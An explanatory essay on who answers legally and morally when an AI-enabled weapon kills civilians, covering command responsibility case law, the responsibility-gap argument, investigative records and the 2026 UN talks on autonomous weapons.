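Suppose one of the platoon's drones mistakes the farm's tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the farmer at the wheel. The battalion had allowed the drones to attack tracked vehicles in front of the trenches, software staff at brigade had set the confidence threshold, and the supplier had retrained the recognition model two nights earlier. An investigator would have to find out who did what, and then decide whether any of it was a crime, a breach of duty or an honest mistake.

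Courts have a doctrine for holding senior officers to account for what their soldiers do. It applies much less easily to drones.

### Superiors who fail to act

Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty without ordering a crime or taking part in it. Prosecutors must show that subordinates under the superior's effective control committed crimes, and that the superior knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent them or punish the culprits.

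In 1998, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the "material ability to prevent and punish" crimes. The case concerned Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Serb detainees in 1992. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp in practice, whatever his formal appointment. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who helped to organise Bosnian forces in the area but could not give the guards orders. In 2001, the appeal judges agreed that formal rank is not necessary and that substantial influence is not enough.

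Effective control has a narrower meaning in the courts than in everyday use. The supplier whose update caused the drone's error had a lot of influence over the attack, but it had no effective control over the brigade's soldiers in the courts' sense because it could not discipline them.

The test suits cases in which practice no longer matches the organisation chart, because judges look at who could really stop the crimes. But if de facto autonomy goes so far that units stop obeying their general altogether, the general may be unable to prevent or punish anything, and so escape liability for their crimes. Prosecutors would then have to show that the general could have acted earlier, or could at least have reported the crimes to someone able to investigate.

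Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors. A commander is liable if he or she knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known, while a civilian superior is liable only if he or she knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. A general who never asks what a strike cell is doing therefore runs a greater legal risk than a civilian official who does the same. The United States has not joined the court, but command responsibility is also part of customary law. If any of Talon Anvil's strikes were crimes, the leaders who received complaints from pilots, analysts and the CIA would struggle to argue that they had no reason to know.

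### Bemba and the remote commander

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement that sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002. They murdered, raped and looted there while he stayed mostly in Congo. The International Criminal Court convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. They said a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure and may consider how a measure would affect military operations. They also found that the trial judges had not properly weighed his letter to the Central African authorities about an investigation. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

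The ruling made distance relevant to what a commander could reasonably have done, but it didn't exempt distant commanders. An officer who watches a drone crew's live video from another continent, and can lock the crew out of the system with one command, has more options than Bemba had from across a river. If jamming cuts the link for a week, the officer's position becomes more like Bemba's.

### Why a drone is not a subordinate

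Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A drone can't form criminal intent, and punishing it would serve no purpose. When it kills the farmer, the brigade commander can therefore be held responsible for failing to prevent a subordinate's crime only if a human subordinate committed one.

Lawyers would more naturally treat the drone as a weapon and ask about the person who used it. But most crimes under the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge. In a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness but not negligence. A commander who carelessly sends out an unreliable drone may therefore not have committed an international crime.

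The difference matters as machines replace soldiers. A commander who should have known that 100 soldiers were murdering farmers can go to prison for doing nothing about it. If 100 badly tested drones kill the same number of farmers, the "should have known" standard may not apply. National law can fill part of this gap. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. Extending command responsibility to machines would fill more of the gap, but courts would have to decide how much an infantry officer should know about a recognition model.

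Command responsibility still applies to the acts of the people who operate and configure the drones. If a pilot deliberately marks a farmer as a target, or a technician removes the ban on attacking houses so that the drones will hit families, a commander who finds out and does nothing is liable in the ordinary way.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame a programmer or commander for what a sufficiently autonomous machine chose to do, and pointless to blame the machine. Since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. For delegated and split control, the argument runs:

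1. People are fully responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Delegation to a machine removes the person from the final choice, and split control spreads the remaining influence and knowledge among many people.
3. In some attacks, therefore, nobody has enough of both.
4. So nobody is fully responsible for those attacks.

The farmer's death seems to fit.

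| Person | What he or she could have changed | What he or she could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineer | How the model learned to recognise vehicles | That it would confuse some vehicles, but not where |
| Brigade software officer | The confidence threshold | That a lower threshold would let through more doubtful targets |
| Battalion commander | Whether the drones could search that strip alone | That some attacks would go wrong, but not which |
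| Platoon commander | Whether to launch, and whether to renew the permission | That a tractor was nearby, but not that the model had changed |
| Pilot | Nothing once the link had failed | Much the same as the platoon commander |

Nobody in the table could have predicted this attack, but that leaves a responsibility gap only under a very demanding version of the argument's opening premise. A drunk driver can't predict which pedestrian the car will hit, but we still blame the driver for taking the risk. Similarly, a commander who launches thousands of drones with a known error rate has accepted some mistaken attacks and can't call them unforeseeable, even if there were good reasons to accept them.

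Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. In his view, a commander who authorises a machine to attack certain targets within set limits remains responsible for the attacks delegated to it. Using a machine where nobody can predict its behaviour is already wrong, so its unpredictability is no excuse. He also denies that a commander can stay innocent by refusing AI altogether, because a slower and less discriminating method may kill civilians who would have survived if the machine had been used.

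His model is a naval captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently collides with another ship. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. This works well as a rule for deciding in advance who must answer, but less well as an account of blame, since the captain loses her post but does not go to prison. She also chose and trained her watch officers to some extent, whereas the platoon commander was given a new recognition model overnight without being told.

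Filler also warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance and lack of control, unfairly leaving the lowest ranks with the blame while keeping the benefits for themselves. On his account, responsibility shifts towards those who write the rules of engagement and authorise the system. In the farmer's case, it would fall on the battalion commander, and on whoever let the supplier retrain the model without notice, before it fell on the pilot.

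Another answer is that responsibility can be shared, as in a team. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers, civilian leaders and commanders share responsibility for autonomous weapons. People who share responsibility can each be fully responsible, rather than each bearing a small part. For example, if two missile officers knowingly turn their keys for an illegal launch, each is fully responsible for it, even though neither could have launched alone.

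This is harder to apply when everyone made a reasonable choice and only the combination was dangerous. The engineer may have accepted a small error rate because a cautious threshold would screen out doubtful cases. The software officer may then have lowered the threshold because the new model was supposed to be better. If nobody had the job of checking the two changes together, the fault lies largely in how the army and its supplier organised the work. Institutions can also have information that none of their decision-makers uses, like the American analyst's note about the school in Minab.

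An institution can pay compensation and reorganise its databases, but it can't go to prison, and its members may use it to avoid personal blame. The argument that AI-enabled weapons leave no one responsible holds when a well-tested weapon, used with care, fails in a way that no one could reasonably have expected, as a shell with a hidden flaw might. But in most of the attacks that worry the argument's supporters, several people are partly to blame and the difficulty is proving it.

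### Blame, crime, discipline and the state

Arguments about the gap often slide between several kinds of responsibility, and a person can be clear of one while still liable under another.

| Kind | The question | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Did this person act wrongly, given what he or she knew and could do? | Anyone, including the person | Blame, remorse, an apology |
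| Criminal | Did this person commit a defined crime with the required state of mind? | A court, on strict proof | Prison |
| Disciplinary | Did this person meet the standards of the post? | Superiors or a military tribunal | A reprimand, loss of command |
| State | Did the country break its international obligations? | Other states, sometimes an international court | Compensation, an apology, guarantees for the future |

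A brigade software officer who secretly lowers the confidence threshold breaks a disciplinary rule even if the drone destroys a real tank. If the drone kills the farmer, the officer may also bear moral blame, but a war-crimes prosecutor would probably lack proof of intent.

De facto autonomy affects state responsibility less than any other kind of responsibility. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Iran could not avoid responsibility for the downing of flight PS752 by showing that the missile operator had no permission to fire. An Iranian military court sentenced the commander of the missile system and nine others to prison in April 2023. That July, Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine brought a case against Iran itself at the International Court of Justice.

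State responsibility still requires a broken obligation, and not every civilian death is evidence of one. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A state whose forces did so but still misidentified the target may have broken no rule, though it can choose to compensate the victims' families.

### What an investigator needs

To apply any of these standards to the farmer's death, an investigator would need answers to four questions.

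To show who set the limits, the file should contain the permission for the strip of ground, the list of target types and the threshold, with the name of everyone who changed them and when they did so.

If the drone's software is retrained every night, investigators would have to establish which version ran. The army would have to keep a working copy of each version so that investigators could run it on the same images and see whether it classifies the tractor as a tank again.

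Investigators need to know what the operator saw. A recording of the original video is not enough, because the operator may have seen a still picture, a label and a countdown instead. An officer who approved "tank, 87 per cent" with ten seconds left faced a different choice from one who watched a clear video of a man on a tractor.

A user name is weak evidence of who approved an attack if the whole shift shares a password. The record should also include how long the person looked at the proposal and how often they refused others, since a single approval can't show whether refusing was a practical option.

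A drone that destroys itself on its target also destroys any log it carries, and if it is jammed, it can't transmit the log first. Investigators may then have only the settings loaded before launch and the last video before the link failed. The early version of the Army's NGC2 command system kept no log of its users' actions, so investigators would also have lacked much of the record from headquarters.

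An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests creating part of the record during the strike. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each item before approving. A review afterwards would record the same details and how staff verified the target. The article notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation. Without one, even a complete record would not show what the commander should have done differently.

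### A good record with nobody punished

Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. He adds that machines can improve traceability, since people under stress have always made decisions that are hard to reconstruct.

The case of the USS Vincennes supports him on both points. In July 1988 this Aegis-equipped American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's data tapes showed that it had been climbing the whole time. Investigators concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably distorted how the crew read their screens.

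Without the tapes, the crew's mistaken account might well have been accepted. The record let investigators establish what happened, but the Navy and the government still had to decide whether anyone should answer for it. The Navy punished no one. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

A record can also lead people to blame the wrong person. If the log of a strike ends with a duty officer's click at 02:06, that officer is the easiest person to accuse, even if they had 20 seconds to decide and a misleading picture of the situation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

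Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. The bill would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. The weapon's records would have to cover the targeting data, the "decision logic", the operators' actions and the commander's identity, in enough detail for a later review.

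The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. That makes it hard to leave the blame with a junior operator. But the named commander may be a general who has never heard of the attack, even though the bill requires that the commander "shall exercise" ultimate discretion and control over the use of force. A law can make a general answerable for 1,000 strikes a day, but the general can't give each of them much thought. Prosecutors in a criminal court would still have to prove what the general knew and did.

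### Minab and the offices that investigate civilian harm

The American inquiry into the Minab strike shows how far practice can fall short of answering the four questions publicly. Anonymous officials have said that some staff saw a recommended target with an outdated label, but the public doesn't know who approved the target or how long that person looked at it. Investigators may have good answers, but the institution under investigation decides when to release them, and in October it planned to wait until after the November elections.

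Earlier inquiries give some idea of what to expect. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Six months later the military published a partly censored report and disciplined 16 people, with penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. It brought no criminal charges, saying that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. After a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, an Air Force general found execution errors and confirmation bias but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

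Criminal charges over Minab therefore look unlikely unless the inquiry finds that someone knew the building was a school. Disciplinary findings are easier to imagine, for example against staff who skipped a required check. But the review by civilian-harm specialists was optional, and several groups had missed the false label over the years. A fair inquiry might conclude that the worst failure was leaving the analyst's warning outside the database, and it would be hard to discipline any individual for that. It could still ask which official was responsible for keeping the two systems connected.

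Kunduz and Kabul also show why the Pentagon needed permanent staff for this work. In 2022, after the Kabul strike, it planned to put civilian-harm specialists in its commands, and that December Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Such specialists help plan strikes, collect reports of deaths, compare them with strike records and pass on lessons. After Hegseth's cuts, Central Command had only one left when the Iran war began.

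By a rough calculation, the cut could delay investigations by years. Suppose one in 100 of the roughly 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran led to a credible report of civilian deaths, and each report took a specialist five working days to assess. Central Command's former team of ten would need 13 weeks to assess the 130 reports. One person would need more than two and a half years, and by then witnesses would have moved away and the officers involved would have changed posts.

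In August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration, to about 70 specialists across the military, which would still be fewer than half the earlier number. Software could help them match reports to strikes, but it can't interview survivors, and the specialists would still depend on commanders to act on their findings.

### The chain of command at the United Nations

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Responsibility has been one of the main disputes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient. Other governments saw a gap, because the laws of war put duties on states and individuals but not on machines.

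Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group of government experts, put forward the draft under discussion at that time. The United Nations' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) says that states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". It also says that states should consider accountability over the weapon's whole life and provide understandable controls, instructions and training. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but insisted that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control of the weapon.

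The campaigners have a point about the wording, because a chain of command shows who should answer for a decision but not whether any of those people made it. The brigade by the river would still have a responsible chain of human command on paper if its duty officer approved every target without reading it.

When the experts met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, In den Bosch dealt with part of this problem. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had added a word to a paragraph on safeguards to make it refer more clearly to the personnel who exercise control over a weapon. He explained that they may not be the same people as those in the broader chain of command, which describes the brigade's software staff quite well.

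Pakistan's delegate argued at the same session that weapons must be traceable and explainable, because otherwise nobody can establish individual accountability or investigate properly after an attack. Russia had objected earlier in the session that such terms were too unclear to accept without definitions. It also wanted to delete a paragraph on states' own mechanisms for dealing with violations, because it regarded the paragraph as interference in states' internal affairs. Since a state that conceals its records can usually conceal its mistakes, Russia's opposition is a serious obstacle to improving investigations through a treaty.

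The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The agreed elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, according to in den Bosch, who listed them at a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs. Before the adoption, in a session the United Nations also transcribed, Türkiye had put on record its view that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant human control of a weapon.

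The review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Reuters, cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

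The conference lost several formal meetings to Russian objections over procedure, and the final talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

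Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly votes by majority, so those states could start treaty talks there without Russian or American consent. States used the same route for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.
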